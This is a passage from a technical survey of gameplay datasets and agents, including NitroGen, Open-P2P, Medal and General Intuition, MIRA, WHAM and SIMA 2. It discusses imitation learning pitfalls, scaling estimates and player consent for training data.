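| Roguelike | 240 | 76.0% | 81.0% | 7% |
| Action-RPG, combat | 30 | 48.3% | 73.3% | 52% |
| Action-RPG, navigation | 30 | 48.0% | 60.0% | 25% |
| Action-RPG, game-specific | 30 | 63.3% | 66.6% | 5% |

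The average gain over the score of the model trained from scratch was 10% for the roguelike and 25% for the action-RPG. In combat, the completion rate rose by 25 percentage points from 48.3%, a relative gain of 52%.

The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) credits NitroGen with a "52% improvement on unseen games", without mentioning that this is the best of several results, for one kind of task in one game, after 30 hours of fine-tuning. The CVPR version of *NitroGen* reports the same results as the preprint, but its abstract claims "competence" instead of "strong competence" and specifies that the transfer to unseen games happens when the model is fine-tuned.

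For the roguelike, doubling the recordings of the game itself helped more than training on all the other games combined. A model trained from scratch on 120 hours of the roguelike beat one given NitroGen's training and then fine-tuned on 60 hours, by 57.8% to 53.0%. With 240 hours from scratch against 120 hours of fine-tuning, the gap was 76.0% to 65.6%. By interpolation, training on tens of thousands of hours of other games helped about as much as increasing the roguelike recordings from 60 to 90 hours.

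The action-RPG gained more than the roguelike, and the team thinks this is because action-RPGs make up 34.9% of the training video hours and roguelikes only 4.9%. The pattern across tasks also makes sense, since combat and navigation are similar in many games while special mechanics are not. But with only one game from each genre, it is hard to separate the effect of genre from other differences between the games.

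### An outside test on Quake

In *Cortex*, Malyshau (2026) ran the released NitroGen model, without fine-tuning, on the first level of the 1996 first-person shooter Quake. In five two-minute attempts, it never finished the level, killed no enemies and died twice. It typically got no further than the second of 15 points along the route.

Malyshau's own policy had only 11 million trainable parameters, on top of an existing vision model, and learned from selected moments in about 475 hours of Quake. In 40 attempts, it never finished the level either, but it got through the opening section every time and killed at least one enemy in 38 attempts.

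The comparison puts NitroGen at a disadvantage because Malyshau had to translate its gamepad actions into keyboard and mouse inputs, and the translation had no jump button. Five attempts are also very few. NitroGen killed some enemies when the game started partway through the level. Still, the test fits the roguelike results in suggesting that a few hundred hours of the right game can be more useful than tens of thousands of hours of others.

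### What overlay videos leave out

The method can use only games that people play with a gamepad and record with a controller overlay. Most of these are action games. Strategy and simulation games, which people usually play with a keyboard and mouse and which depend more on planning, are much rarer in the data.

The figure of 1,000 games overstates the dataset's variety because the hours are unevenly distributed. *NitroGen* reports that 15 games have more than 1,000 hours each, so together they supply at least 15,000 of the 40,000 hours. Another 233 games have less than an hour each.

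NitroGen can't follow language or make long plans. The team describes it as a fast-reacting model and intends it as a starting point that others could extend with instructions and reinforcement learning. Unlike VPT's labelled web videos, NitroGen's dataset is public, along with the model and the test tasks.

A later dataset, *AceAction-5M*, adds some of the missing language descriptions. It covers 42 games and describes each stretch of play at three levels: the overall task, the subgoals in order, and the action at each moment. A task might be to approach a building, scout the entrance, fight the enemy there and retreat to cover. A vision-language model wrote the descriptions from the video and the recorded inputs, and two other models had to approve them. Human reviewers then examined 500 of the recordings, and 95.8% of their verdicts were favourable.

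*AceAction-5M* combines its own recordings with existing ones, including some from VPT, but does not use NitroGen's, whose gamepad labels would not have fitted its format of keys and mouse movements. The paper does not report training a policy on the new dataset, so it is not yet known how much the descriptions help an agent carry out a longer task.

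## Recordings by paid players: Open-P2P

Player2 (Elefant AI), a company that wants to build AI teammates and computer-controlled characters for games, paid experienced players to record their screens and inputs together. Its labels are therefore exact, whereas VPT's inverse dynamics model and NitroGen's overlay reader both make mistakes that carry over to the policies trained on their labels. In January 2026, Player2 released the recordings as Open-P2P, along with its code and a policy called Pixels2Play, or P2P.

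The collection holds more than 8,300 hours of gameplay at 20 frame-action pairs a second, or about 600 million pairs. Yue and colleagues list 44 games, including two simple ones they built for testing. Twelve are small games on Roblox, a platform where users make and share their own games. Most of the rest are shooters and racing games, but the list also includes Goat Simulator and a pressure-washing game. The team did not try to balance the hours across games.

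A recording with exact inputs may still not be useful, since the player may have left the recorder running after the game ended or captured the wrong screen. Automatic checks flagged any recording in which one key was down for more than 60% of the frames, more than six keys were down at once, or the player did almost nothing. They also flagged recordings whose actions were very unlikely according to an early version of the policy. People then reviewed the flagged recordings and a random sample of the others.

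Larger labelled collections have appeared since Open-P2P. Reka has released over 10,000 hours, but all from professional matches in a single game. Open-P2P's strength is its range of games. *AceAction-5M* reuses 811.5 hours of Open-P2P's recordings, and *GameHorizon Suite* (2026) offers recordings from 21 big-budget games.

### Instructions written afterwards

The team also wanted an agent that people could direct in words, which requires recordings paired with instructions. The players had mostly been told only to play well and vary their choices, so the team used a commercial vision-language model to generate instructions that someone might have given them, based on the videos.

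This has no single right answer, because the same ten seconds of running could fit "find the exit" or "get away from the monster". Timing is also difficult, because commercial models often process only about one frame per second, and an instruction such as "turn left" is wrong as soon as the player has turned. In its prompt, the team asked for goals with visible landmarks, such as "move toward the skull gate", and ruled out directions. It also required at least eight seconds between most instructions and told the model to skip repetitive events, such as eating small prey.

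Each instruction has a start and end time and applies for a few seconds to a few minutes. Steps without an instruction get a default token. *AceAction-5M* describes the instructions as sparse because they give goals but not the smaller steps that lead to them.

### Taking over when the agent gets stuck

To collect examples of recovering from mistakes, the team let a trained policy play while an annotator watched. When the policy got stuck or started behaving strangely, the annotator took the controls, brought it back to a normal situation and handed control back.

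Suppose the agent pushes against a wall for 30 seconds and the annotator then takes two seconds to turn it around. Only the annotator's 40 steps count towards the training loss. If the agent's 600 steps also counted, the policy would learn to imitate its own mistake.

With DAgger, an expert would choose the right action for each of those 600 steps. Taking over is much easier for a person, but it yields labels only from when they step in. These corrections make up less than 1% of the labelled data, or less than about 83 hours. Yue and colleagues did not compare policies trained with and without them, so it isn't clear how much they help.

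### A decision every 50 milliseconds

NitroGen's developers could pause the game while their policy computed its next actions. Player2 wants its agents to play live with people, so P2P has to choose an action every 50 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 5090.

For this reason the team trained a small model from scratch instead of fine-tuning a vision-language model, which typically turns each image into hundreds of tokens. P2P shrinks the frame to 192 by 192 pixels and turns it into one token. Each step takes 12 tokens: one for the image, one for the instruction, one that gives the model some extra computation, one from which it predicts the action, and eight that record the action taken. The model uses ten seconds of play as history, which takes 2,400 tokens. At 300 tokens per image, the images alone would take 60,000.

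Using fewer tokens per image reduces accuracy somewhat. *Learning to play* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of an earlier version in which predictions improved with more tokens per image.

The main model runs once per step and outputs a single token that represents the whole action. A separate three-layer action decoder expands this token into the eight action tokens. It predicts each one from those before it, so the choice of one key can depend on keys already chosen. This makes the policy about five times as fast as running the main model eight times per step, once for each token.

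The largest version of P2P, with 1.2 billion parameters, can make 40 decisions a second, twice as many as it needs. But in the tests a second graphics card rendered the game, so the margin would be smaller on a computer with only one card.

### Braking because the brake light is on

P2P's history includes its own past actions, which makes it vulnerable to causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from pictures that show both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives by itself, it never starts braking, because the light only comes on after the brake is applied.

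If the dashboard is covered, the network has to rely on its view of the road and learns to drive properly. So an imitating agent can get worse with more information. Checking its predictions on unseen recordings doesn't reveal the problem, since the dashboard light predicts the driver's actions just as well there.

De Haan and colleagues demonstrated this with the video game Pong by printing the previous action as a number in the corner of the picture. The network that saw the number predicted the expert's moves better than the one that didn't, but played worse. They also cite another group's experiment in Grand Theft Auto V. A driving policy that knew the car's recent path predicted better than one that didn't, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. These networks were small by today's standards.

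*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named the version of this failure that matters most for games the "copycat problem", in which the policy learns to repeat its previous action. Repeating it is wrong only when the player presses or releases something, which is when playing well requires a decision.

Player2's first two versions both had this problem. When the policy could see past actions, its predictions looked good but it was useless at playing. The team therefore hid past actions, but this kept the policy from adjusting to an unfamiliar mouse as a person does, by noticing how far each movement turns the view. In *Pixels to Play*, Yue and colleagues wrote that they expected to restore the action history once they had larger models and more data.

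The 2026 version again gives the agent its past actions as input. Yue and colleagues report that the agent now holds a direction for a while or pauses briefly, as people do, whereas a version without this history acts almost continuously. They attribute the improvement to the action decoder and the larger dataset. This explanation is incomplete, because the October 2025 version already had an action decoder and about 7,000 hours of recordings, and it still played very badly when given its past actions. The newer models are also up to three times as large and handle past actions somewhat differently, and either change may have mattered.

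### A toy version of the problem

The team built a very small driving task to study causal confusion in isolation. At each step, a network receives five numbers and has to decide whether to brake. One number shows whether there is an obstacle ahead, one shows whether the brake was on in the previous step, and three are random noise. The recordings show a driver who brakes exactly when there is an obstacle.

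Suppose each obstacle stays for ten steps and the road is then clear for ten. A network that brakes whenever the brake light is on makes two mistakes in these 20 steps, one when the obstacle appears and one when it disappears. It is right 90% of the time on the recordings but would never brake if it drove the car.

The team measured what a network had learned with

c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on)

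If a network gives braking a probability of 0.9 in the first situation and 0.1 in the second, c is about 2.2. A network that follows the light might instead give 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second, making c about −2.2.

All networks with more than one layer eventually learned to respond to the obstacle, and deeper ones learned it faster. A linear network made no progress, even though a linear rule can solve the task perfectly.

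More data helps in the toy task because the obstacle predicts the driver's action perfectly and the light doesn't. Every change from clear road to obstacle is evidence against using the light to predict the action. Real recordings may not provide this evidence. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robotics case where a model can reproduce part of the correct output exactly by copying its input. Copying is then the best possible solution to the imitation problem, a shortcut "which no amount of data removes".

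### Swapping the frames

Nobody can list the true causes of a player's actions in Quake, so for the full-sized models the team tested something simpler: how much the predictions depend on the screen. The test works as follows:

1. Take 32 recorded sequences of frames and actions, and divide each into ten equal chunks.
2. Replace each frame, with a probability of one half, by a frame from a different scene in the same game. Leave the actions as they were.
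3. At the end of every chunk, compare the policy's prediction for the original sequence with its prediction for the altered one.
4. Measure each difference with the KL divergence, and add up all 320 results.

In symbols, with o for the original frames, õ for the altered ones and a for the actions:

score = Σ KL( f(o, a) || f(õ, a) )

Suppose the player has been holding W, and the policy gives W a probability of 0.95 for the next step. If half the frames change and the probability stays at 0.95, the policy is just continuing the key press, and this comparison adds nothing to the score. If the new frames show a wall and the probability falls to 0.5, the comparison adds about 0.49.

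The team trained models of four sizes, from 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on between 6% and 100% of about 7,000 hours of play. The score generally rose with model size and the amount of data, but larger models did not reliably score higher on the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames, or a little over 400 hours.

The score measures whether a policy reacts to the picture, but not whether it reacts to the right part of the picture. In the original example, the picture includes the brake light on the dashboard. A policy that relied on that light would react strongly to swapped frames and score well, but still crash. The score also keeps rising after a model begins to overfit, so the team compared models at the point where each had its lowest test loss. The results are good evidence that models copy their past actions less when they are larger and trained on more gameplay, but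 the test does not support the broader claim of "causal reasoning" in the paper's title.

### How much more play would help

The same experiments gave a scaling law, a formula for how the test loss falls as the data grow. For the largest model, it is

L(D) = 1.111 + (17/D)^0.2336

where D is the number of training frames. The loss here is the perplexity of the policy's keyboard predictions. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the policy always predicted the right keys with certainty, and 1.111 means it typically gives them a probability of about 90%. According to the formula, no amount of data would get this model below 1.111, since players' choices are partly unpredictable.

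More data can reduce only the second term. With all 500 million frames, it comes to about 0.018, for a total loss of 1.129. Doubling the data shrinks the second term by about 15%. To halve it, D has to grow by a factor of

2^(1/0.2336) ≈ 19

From a starting point of 7,000 hours, lowering the loss from 1.129 to 1.120 would take roughly 136,000 hours of play. At the $20 an hour that OpenAI paid its Minecraft players, the recordings would cost about $2.7 million.

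It's hard to know how much such a small fall in perplexity improves play, though it sounds like very little for the money. Most keyboard steps are easy to predict because the player is still holding the same keys, so a better policy may differ from a worse one in only a few steps out of a hundred. The formula also doesn't cover aiming. The team left out mouse movements because some of the games don't use the mouse, which made the mouse results noisy.

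The estimate is also rough. The formula has three constants fitted to only five dataset sizes, the largest about 17 times the smallest, and the estimate extrapolates to a dataset 19 times the size of the largest.

A separate experiment shows that a lower test loss does not reliably mean better play. The team trained an inverse dynamics model on its labelled recordings and used it to label about ten times as much public video. It has not released the video because it doesn't own the copyright. It trained a 600-million-parameter policy on these pseudo-labels, then fine-tuned it on the labelled recordings. The test loss was substantially lower than without the extra video, but people who watched both agents play did not significantly prefer the one trained with it. Yue and colleagues suspect that unrelated videos taught that agent movements that looked out of place in the test games.

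Pseudo-labels may help more when exact labels are scarce. In *Pixels to Play*, Yue and colleagues trained a policy on a tenth of their labelled data and got a perplexity of 1.40. Adding pseudo-labelled video lowered the perplexity to 1.08, though training on all the labelled data gave a better result. They did not report whether the agent played better.

### Frames that only looked the same

Early versions of P2P predicted players' actions well on recordings but "often failed to take any actions" in a live game, another fault that the test loss did not reveal.

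The live frames differed from the training frames in two ways that a person would hardly notice. First, recordings have to be compressed for upload and storage, and the team compressed them again when shrinking them to 192 by 192 pixels, whereas live frames reach the policy uncompressed. Second, a Python program shrank the training frames and a Rust program shrank the live ones, and their outputs looked identical but had different pixel values.

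To measure the effect of compression, the team recorded a few uncompressed videos, compressed them with various settings, and compared the policy's predictions on the original and compressed versions. Heavier compression changed the predictions more. Storing colours as red, green and blue values changed them less than the usual video format did, but Nvidia's hardware encoders support only the usual format.

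The team made the two resizing programs produce bit-for-bit identical output, and used several levels of compression so that the policy would not depend on any one level. It also applied small random rotations, colour shifts, blur and noise to the training frames. These changes greatly reduced the difference, but some remains because the players' recordings are compressed before they reach the team.

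Anyone who trains on web video has the same problem, usually with less control over it. Baker and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their largest Minecraft model.

### How well it plays

The team tested each model 16 times in its two home-made games. In Hovercraft, the agent drives one lap of a track. In Simple-FPS, it exchanges fire with an enemy, and its score is the number of hits it lands minus the number it takes. The table gives averages, with the standard deviation after the ± sign:

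| Parameters | Hovercraft lap, seconds | Simple-FPS score | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 41.1 ± 8.8 | 25.3 ± 6.5 | 80 |
| 300 million | 41.7 ± 8.2 | 25.1 ± 5.6 | 64 |
| 600 million | 38.1 ± 4.2 | 26.5 ± 10.4 | 62 |
| 1.2 billion | 36.8 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 3.7 | 40 |

The largest model drove the fastest and most consistent laps. The shooting scores are too close together to rank the models.

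The team used human judges for commercial games. Each model produced 18 videos from Doom and Quake, with three starting points in each game, and two from Roblox games. The judges, who did not know which model was playing, counted how often it walked into walls, shot at nothing, missed a target, moved unnaturally, stood idle or shook the camera.

Judges generally preferred the larger models. In Doom and Quake, the published scores average 4.2, 4.8, 6.4 and 6.7 faults per 100 seconds, from the largest model to the smallest. Nearly all of the difference between the three largest comes from Quake. Fault counts are also a poor measure of progress, since an agent can walk smoothly in the wrong direction.

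Yue and colleagues describe their best model as competitive with human players in a variety of 3D games. The judges compared the models only with each other, so the test doesn't show how the best model compares with human players. The project page has a video of the agent playing against a person, but only of one match.

Yue and colleagues tested the effect of instructions in a Quake maze where the player has to press three red buttons to open a door. The agent pressed all three in about 20% of attempts without an instruction and in about 80% when told to "press the red button". They explain that many of the recorded players pressed the buttons while turning round, so a policy that imitates their movements can easily fail to learn that the presses matter.

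Each condition had only five attempts, so these percentages represent one and four successes. If the instruction had no effect and the five successes fell at random among the ten attempts, a result at least this favourable would occur about one time in ten. But all four models did better with the instruction, so luck is a less likely explanation. An earlier version, also given five attempts per condition, had mixed results. Telling it to pick up a shotgun in Doom raised its successes from one to five, but telling it to go to a door raised them only from one to two. The team says the current model can follow only simple instructions that resemble those in its training data.

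### Games it had not seen

All of these tests used games that were in the training data. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five games outside that data. P2P averaged 0.037 on them, on a scale where most scores fall between 0 and 1. On the three games where the paper also reports a score for random key presses, P2P averaged 0.029 and random play averaged 0.032.

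Their own policy averaged 0.640 on the five games after training on only 150 hours of scripted play. A language model wrote small practice games in Roblox and the scripts that played them. The scripts could read the exact position of every enemy and obstacle from the game's code, but had to act through the keyboard and mouse. The team added similar scripted play from Minecraft and kept only the attempts that completed the instructed task.

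Much of that lead may come from building the policy on a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, whereas P2P learned almost everything from gameplay. The choice of practice games clearly mattered too. When Liu and colleagues trained a different vision-language model on only the Minecraft part, it averaged 0.028 on the same five games.

They also compared human and scripted play in Minecraft by training the same model separately on about 8.7 hours of each. On tasks left out of training, the model trained on scripted play had a success rate 10 to 18 percentage points higher. A script does exactly what its instruction says and then stops, whereas people wander and do other things on the way. With 40 hours of human play, the model did better than the one trained on scripted play at crafting and other menu tasks, but still did worse overall.

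## Logs held by platforms and publishers: Medal and Bleeding Edge

Player2 had to pay for every session it recorded, but a company whose product already records people's play gets the footage as a by-product. The largest known private supply of such footage comes from Medal, a service for saving and sharing short video game clips. Its software runs in the background while people play and can detect and save exciting moments automatically. According to Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026), Medal has more than 17 million monthly players and is on track for 3 billion uploaded clips a year.

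In October 2025 Medal's founder, Pim de Witte, moved to a new sister company, General Intuition, which trains agents and world models on Medal's clips. Most of what outsiders know about the collection comes from these two companies, and both benefit if it sounds large and useful.

### What a clip records

Medal says its software translates each input that is clearly part of the game into a simple verb, such as "jump" or "rudder-left", and discards the original input. It ignores chat boxes and login screens, and it stops recording when the player switches to another program. This is meant to protect players' privacy by preventing anyone from using the log to work out what they typed.

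The verbs have an advantage over ordinary action labels because "jump" means the same thing whichever button a player uses for it. But an agent that plays with a mouse and keyboard also has to learn how far to move the mouse and how long to hold a key, and Medal mentions neither in its descriptions of the system.

A program may still be able to recover the original key presses from the video if the player turned on an input overlay, which becomes part of the picture. NitroGen's program reads presses this way, and Medal lists controller overlays among the data its models use.

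Neither company gives the share of clips that include recorded inputs. Latent Space's *World Models & General Intuition*, the notes to a December 2025 podcast interview with de Witte, mentions 3.8 billion "action-labeled" clips. It gives the same number for all the highlights on the platform, which would mean every clip had labels. But the overlays are optional, and Medal's *Video Overlays* says the line showing how active the player was appears only if the keyboard and mouse overlay was on during recording. Unless the software also logs actions without the overlay, many clips probably have no recorded inputs. "Action-labeled" could also include pseudo-labels from an inverse dynamics model, since the clips with inputs would be good data for training one.

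The typical length of a clip is just as uncertain. *Action-Labeled Gameplay Enables Control*, an analysis by the market research firm Sacra, mentions more than 1 billion hours of video. That would average about 16 minutes for each of the 3.8 billion clips, which is very long for a highlight. The figure may include full-length recordings, or it may be wrong. At 30 seconds a clip, the total would be about 32 million hours.

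### Highlights as training data

People save clips they want to show others. GamesBeat asked de Witte in *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models* whether this skews the data towards victories. He called the criticism shallow, said the company has access to all sorts of data, and argued that it is better to start with a very large dataset than a small one. He didn't say how much footage of ordinary play the company has.

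The argument for highlights is that they contain many events that are rare in ordinary play. Takahashi (2026), in *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation for training models*, quotes de Witte as saying that Medal sees more accidents in simulators on any given day than happen in the whole United States. De Witte offers no data for this, but the general point is reasonable because someone recording ordinary driving would wait a long time for a crash.

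Players also save funny failures. In GamesBeat's *Medal appoints Ken Colton as CEO following General Intuition spin-off*, Colton says his favourite clip shows someone falling in the game Peak and hitting every bomb plant on the way down.

However, behaviour cloning copies how often people do things, and highlights distort these frequencies. Suppose players reach a ledge 1,000 times. They take the stairs 900 times and try a risky jump 100 times, landing it 20 times. They save clips of all 20 successful jumps, and nine of the walks down the stairs end up in clips by chance. The clips then show a jump in 20 cases out of 29, or 69%. A policy that copies this rate but jumps only as well as the players do will fall 55% of the times it reaches the ledge, compared with 8% for the players.

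Collecting more clips in the same way would not correct this bias. General Intuition would need complete sessions, or an estimate of how often players save each kind of moment, so that it could give rare moments less weight. Medal also plans to clip every game automatically by learning from the moments people save, which would extend the bias to players who never save clips themselves.

Highlights also leave out recovery from dull mistakes. Few people would save a clip of themselves walking into a wall and turning round, but an imitating agent needs such examples because its errors compound. Clips probably also contain little ordinary play from the start of a game, and extra training on that kind of play improved VPT's agent.

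The bias may do less harm to a world model, which learns what follows from an action and doesn't have to copy how often people choose it. To predict crashes, it needs examples of them in its training data. The notes to de Witte's podcast interview mention a plan to use clips, including ones of "negative events", for reinforcement learning inside world models. But a world model could still learn that risky jumps always work if the clips show only successful ones and the input is labeled only as "jump".

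General Intuition has also begun to pay for recordings, through a platform called Nerve. According to its *Nerve Privacy Policy* (2026), a draft from May, Nerve pays people to play specific games and records which keys they press, when and for how long. Medal's software discards this information, so the company apparently has uses for more detail than the verbs Medal keeps. Because Nerve chooses the tasks, it could also collect the routine play that is missing from clips.

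### What buyers and investors have offered

Around the middle of 2024, de Witte asked several AI labs whether they wanted to train agents on Medal's data. "We received multiple acquisition offers very quickly," he said in Sources' *A new bet on what comes after LLMs*. One reportedly came from OpenAI, which offered $500 million late that year because it wanted to train on the videos. The source is The Information's *Why OpenAI Offered to Pay $500 Million For A Startup With Videogame Data*, which relies on one unnamed person. OpenAI, Medal and General Intuition declined to comment.

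At VPT's rate of $20 an hour, $500 million would buy 25 million hours of play with exact labels. If the report is right, OpenAI probably wanted something that hiring players could not easily provide, such as the variety of games or a supply that grows every day. The price would also have covered a working business.

General Intuition announced $133.7 million in funding in October 2025. It then raised $320 million at a $2.3 billion valuation, and another $220 million at a $6.2 billion valuation in September 2026. Some reports date the $320 million round to January 2026 and others to June. The company completed the round in January, according to GamesBeat's interview, and Axios' *General Intuition raises $320 million to develop AI from gaming* (2026) covered the announcement in June.

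These prices suggest that investors think the data would be hard to replace. But the valuation nearly tripled in about eight months, while the expected number of clips per year rose only from 2.5 billion to 3 billion, so the amount of data can't explain most of the increase. Investors are also paying for the research team, which includes people who built several earlier world models, and for results such as the transfer to robots that de Witte reports.

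De Witte says leading robotics models train on less than 1% of the action data available to General Intuition. Nobody outside the company can check this without knowing how long the clips are and what share of them include inputs.

### MIRA: a world model trained on bots

MIRA, one of General Intuition's best-documented models, uses no Medal clips. It is a world model of Rocket League, a football game played with rocket-powered cars. General Intuition built it with Kyutai, a French research lab, and Epic Games, which owns Rocket League.

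Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) trained MIRA on 10,000 hours of two-against-two matches in which a bot called Nexto drove all four cars. Each match produced four synchronised videos, one from each player's point of view, for a total of about 40,000 hours of labelled video.

Nexto chooses an action 15 times a second based on the game's internal state, such as the positions and speeds of the cars and the ball, rather than the image on the screen. The recording software translates these actions into presses of nine keys. MIRA learns only from the video and the key presses.

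MIRA predicts what each of the four players will see next from the recent frames and the keys they are all pressing. It has 5 billion parameters and generates 20 frames a second on a single Nvidia B200 graphics processor, which is fast enough for people to play in its simulated matches live. An encoder makes this speed possible by compressing the video to about 1/192 of its original size. The model predicts ten compressed frames a second, and a decoder turns each one into two ordinary frames.

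Compounding error affects world models too, because each predicted frame becomes part of the input for the next. Hu and colleagues therefore trained MIRA with a different, random amount of noise added to each frame, which taught it to continue from imperfect pictures. MIRA trained only on short clips, but its picture quality held steady for five minutes, the longest period the researchers measured. They also saw it run for hours without breaking down.

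The model produced believable pictures early in training, and most of the training time went to learning the consequences of actions. Video without action labels might have been enough for the first stage, but the second requires data on which keys each player pressed. Models that received all four players' views and actions also predicted the game much better than single-player models, which had to infer what the other cars would do.

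Using bots made the matches reproducible and avoided the need to recruit players. But as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, every car plays in the same style, and the matches take place in only three arenas. MIRA shows that General Intuition can build a good world model from exact labels, but it doesn't test how useful Medal's highlights are.

Part of the training data is public. General Intuition and Kyutai's *Rocket Science* lists 15,769 matches for training, cut into about 1.8 million pieces of roughly four seconds each. These total about 2,000 hours, a fifth of what MIRA trained on.

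### Complete matches from Bleeding Edge

A publisher can record human players on its own servers, with exact inputs and without anyone selecting the best moments. Microsoft did this with Bleeding Edge, a four-against-four fighting game from its studio Ninja Theory. Its researchers used the recordings to train the World and Human Action Model (WHAM) (Kanervisto et al., *Nature*, 2025). The recordings total over 60,000 hours, or more than seven years of continuous play. Players agreed to the recording in the licence agreement they accepted before their first game.

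WHAM predicts both the next frame and the next controller action, so it can serve as a world model or as an imitating policy. Microsoft presented it mainly as a tool for game designers. Wen's *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation (Supplementary Video 1)* shows how a designer could start from a single promotional image and explore different ways the game might continue. Hu and colleagues point out that WHAM, unlike MIRA, takes in one player's controls and treats the other players as part of the environment.

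Complete matches include the waiting, walking and losing that players leave out of highlights. However, all 60,000 hours come from one game. NitroGen's results suggest that training on them would produce a good agent for Bleeding Edge but help much less with other games.

Some publishers let players save replays, which are match records that outside researchers can also use. *Esports World Model Dataset* (2026) draws on replays from ordinary ranked players and professionals in StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Counter-Strike 2. It covers 3,053 games and maps, or about 4,880 hours when each player's time is counted separately. The dataset keeps each game's own commands, so a model trained on all three must handle three different sets of actions.

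### Who can object

Players who upload gameplay footage may not want companies to train on it, and the hosting platform and the game's publisher may object for their own reasons.

On Medal, the uploader is usually the player. Medal's *Opt-Out of AI Training* says the company may use uploaded clips and their metadata while a setting called "AI Research and Development" is on. Users who don't want this have to turn the setting off. Medal promises that opting out will remove all of a user's past data, but does not say what happens to models already trained on that data.

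At least one version of Medal's terms gave users less control over their clips. Dimalsing's *This service holds onto content that you've deleted* quotes an undated version that let the company keep deleted content for a "commercially reasonable period of time" and go on using clips that other users had shared. The terms may have changed since.

An opt-out also covers only the account holder. A clip of a multiplayer match shows how other people played, and they may never have used Medal.

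Paid players give up more control. Under Nerve's draft policy, General Intuition owns the recordings and keeps them indefinitely, even after a player closes their account. Nerve accepts only adults, who at least know they are playing to produce training data.

Whether users are opted in by default probably has a large effect on how much data a platform can use. In August 2026, Amazon began training its generative models on content from Twitch, its live-streaming service, unless streamers opted out, according to OECD's *Amazon Trains Generative AI on Twitch Content by Default, Prompting Privacy Backlash* (2026). Twitch's chief product officer, Mike Minton, explained in a live chat that "if it was opt-in, nobody would opt-in" (quoted by TechCentral.ie). Within hours, nearly 14,000 people had upvoted a demand to make the setting opt-in, according to Engadget's *How to stop Twitch from training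 AI on your streams*.

If Minton is right, Medal's supply also depends on most users not changing the setting. Sacra's *Consent Shifts Threaten Data Moat* similarly argues that General Intuition's advantage rests partly on permissions, and could shrink if users or regulators became less comfortable with training on clips, even if the company's models stayed just as good.

YouTube, by contrast, turns off training by outside companies by default. *Your content & third-party training* explains that creators can allow it for particular companies. YouTube's terms also prohibit unauthorised use of the videos. This matters for projects such as NitroGen, which took videos from YouTube. The terms don't settle the copyright question, however, since some countries have exceptions that may allow training without the owner's permission.

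The publisher's rights are separate from the player's. Medal tells its users that their data belongs to them, but a clip also contains the game's artwork, characters and often music, which the player didn't make. Bots played every match in the Rocket League recordings used for MIRA, so there was no human player to ask, but General Intuition and Kyutai still distribute the recordings with Epic's permission, according to the dataset's notice. The licence allows only non-commercial use, and commercial use of Rocket League content requires separate permission from Epic.

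General Intuition has tried to reassure publishers that it is not a competitor. "We don't build models that predict pixels or compete with game developers," de Witte told GamesBeat in an interview published in June 2026. The *MIRA* paper, which appeared the following month, describes a model that generates playable video of an existing game. Epic had agreed to the project, but other publishers whose games appear in Medal's clips have reason to ask what General Intuition might build from those clips.

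Licensing the data from publishers would avoid much of this uncertainty. Worldmodeldata, a start-up in Cambridge, licenses footage and engine data from games built with the Unreal and Unity engines. It packages the video with the players' inputs and the 3D state of the game. Dina reports in *Worldmodeldata raises £7M to train AI on video games* (2026) that the company had investors but no signed customer contracts in July 2026, so it had yet to show that AI developers would pay for licensed gameplay.

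## Agents built on language models: SIMA 2, Game-TARS and Lumine

A recording shows what a player did, but little of what the player already knew, such as how to read a menu or what a campfire is for. Text from the web is full of such knowledge. Some developers therefore begin with a vision-language model, which has learned from web text and images, and train it further on recorded play until it can also act. (Player2 trained its Open-P2P policy from scratch for the sake of speed.)

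Three agents built on language models appeared within a few weeks of each other in late 2025. Game-TARS and Lumine come from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, and SIMA 2 comes from Google DeepMind.

### Key presses as text

A language model can already write, so the simplest way to make it act is to have it write key presses. Lumine receives a screenshot every 200 milliseconds and outputs one line of text (*Lumine*, 2025). The line starts with three numbers for the movement of the mouse and its wheel, followed by six groups of keys, each covering 33 milliseconds.

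If a treasure chest is to the right, the line might start with 92, 0 and 0, which turns the view right. Then it might list Shift and W three times to run to the chest, F and W twice, and F once to open it. A small program turns the line into real inputs, so the network needs no new parts.

*Game-TARS* (2025) uses three basic commands: move the mouse by a certain distance, click a mouse button, and press one or more keys. With less than 10 billion tokens of training data, this format did worse than one where the agent names the on-screen object it wants to click. But naming objects requires a lot of processing for each game's recordings. Basic inputs are the same in every program, so the team could pool recordings from hundreds of games, and the difference in performance shrank as the data grew.

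### How SIMA 2 learned from people

Google DeepMind (2024) trained SIMA 1 to follow instructions in games whose developers had agreed to take part. It learned language from scratch, so it understood only the vocabulary in its annotated recordings, and it couldn't reply. For *SIMA 2* (2025), the SIMA Team replaced that model with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's Gemini model. SIMA 2 writes its keyboard and mouse actions as text, which can also include replies to the user or private reasoning.

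Most of the training data by volume came from paid players in three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3. The paper does not give the number of hours they played.

The team added language to the gameplay recordings in two ways. Some participants played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with a "Setter" who watched the game and gave instructions and a "Solver" who carried them out. The Setter's instruction comes before the action, so the recording shows how a person responds to it. A description written afterwards, like Open-P2P's instructions, may not match what the player had in mind.

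The team then cut the recordings into short clips, each with one instruction. The clips contained no reasoning or conversation, so the team chose a relatively small set of good examples and had the larger Gemini Pro write what the agent might have thought and said at each point. The added text had to fit what was visible on the screen and what the player did next. The examples also included null actions after the end of a task, to teach the agent to stop.

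During this training, the team mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data so that the model would not lose its ability to talk and reason. The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. People placed at random points in the games suggested most of these tasks, and the team removed any that a person couldn't finish in time.

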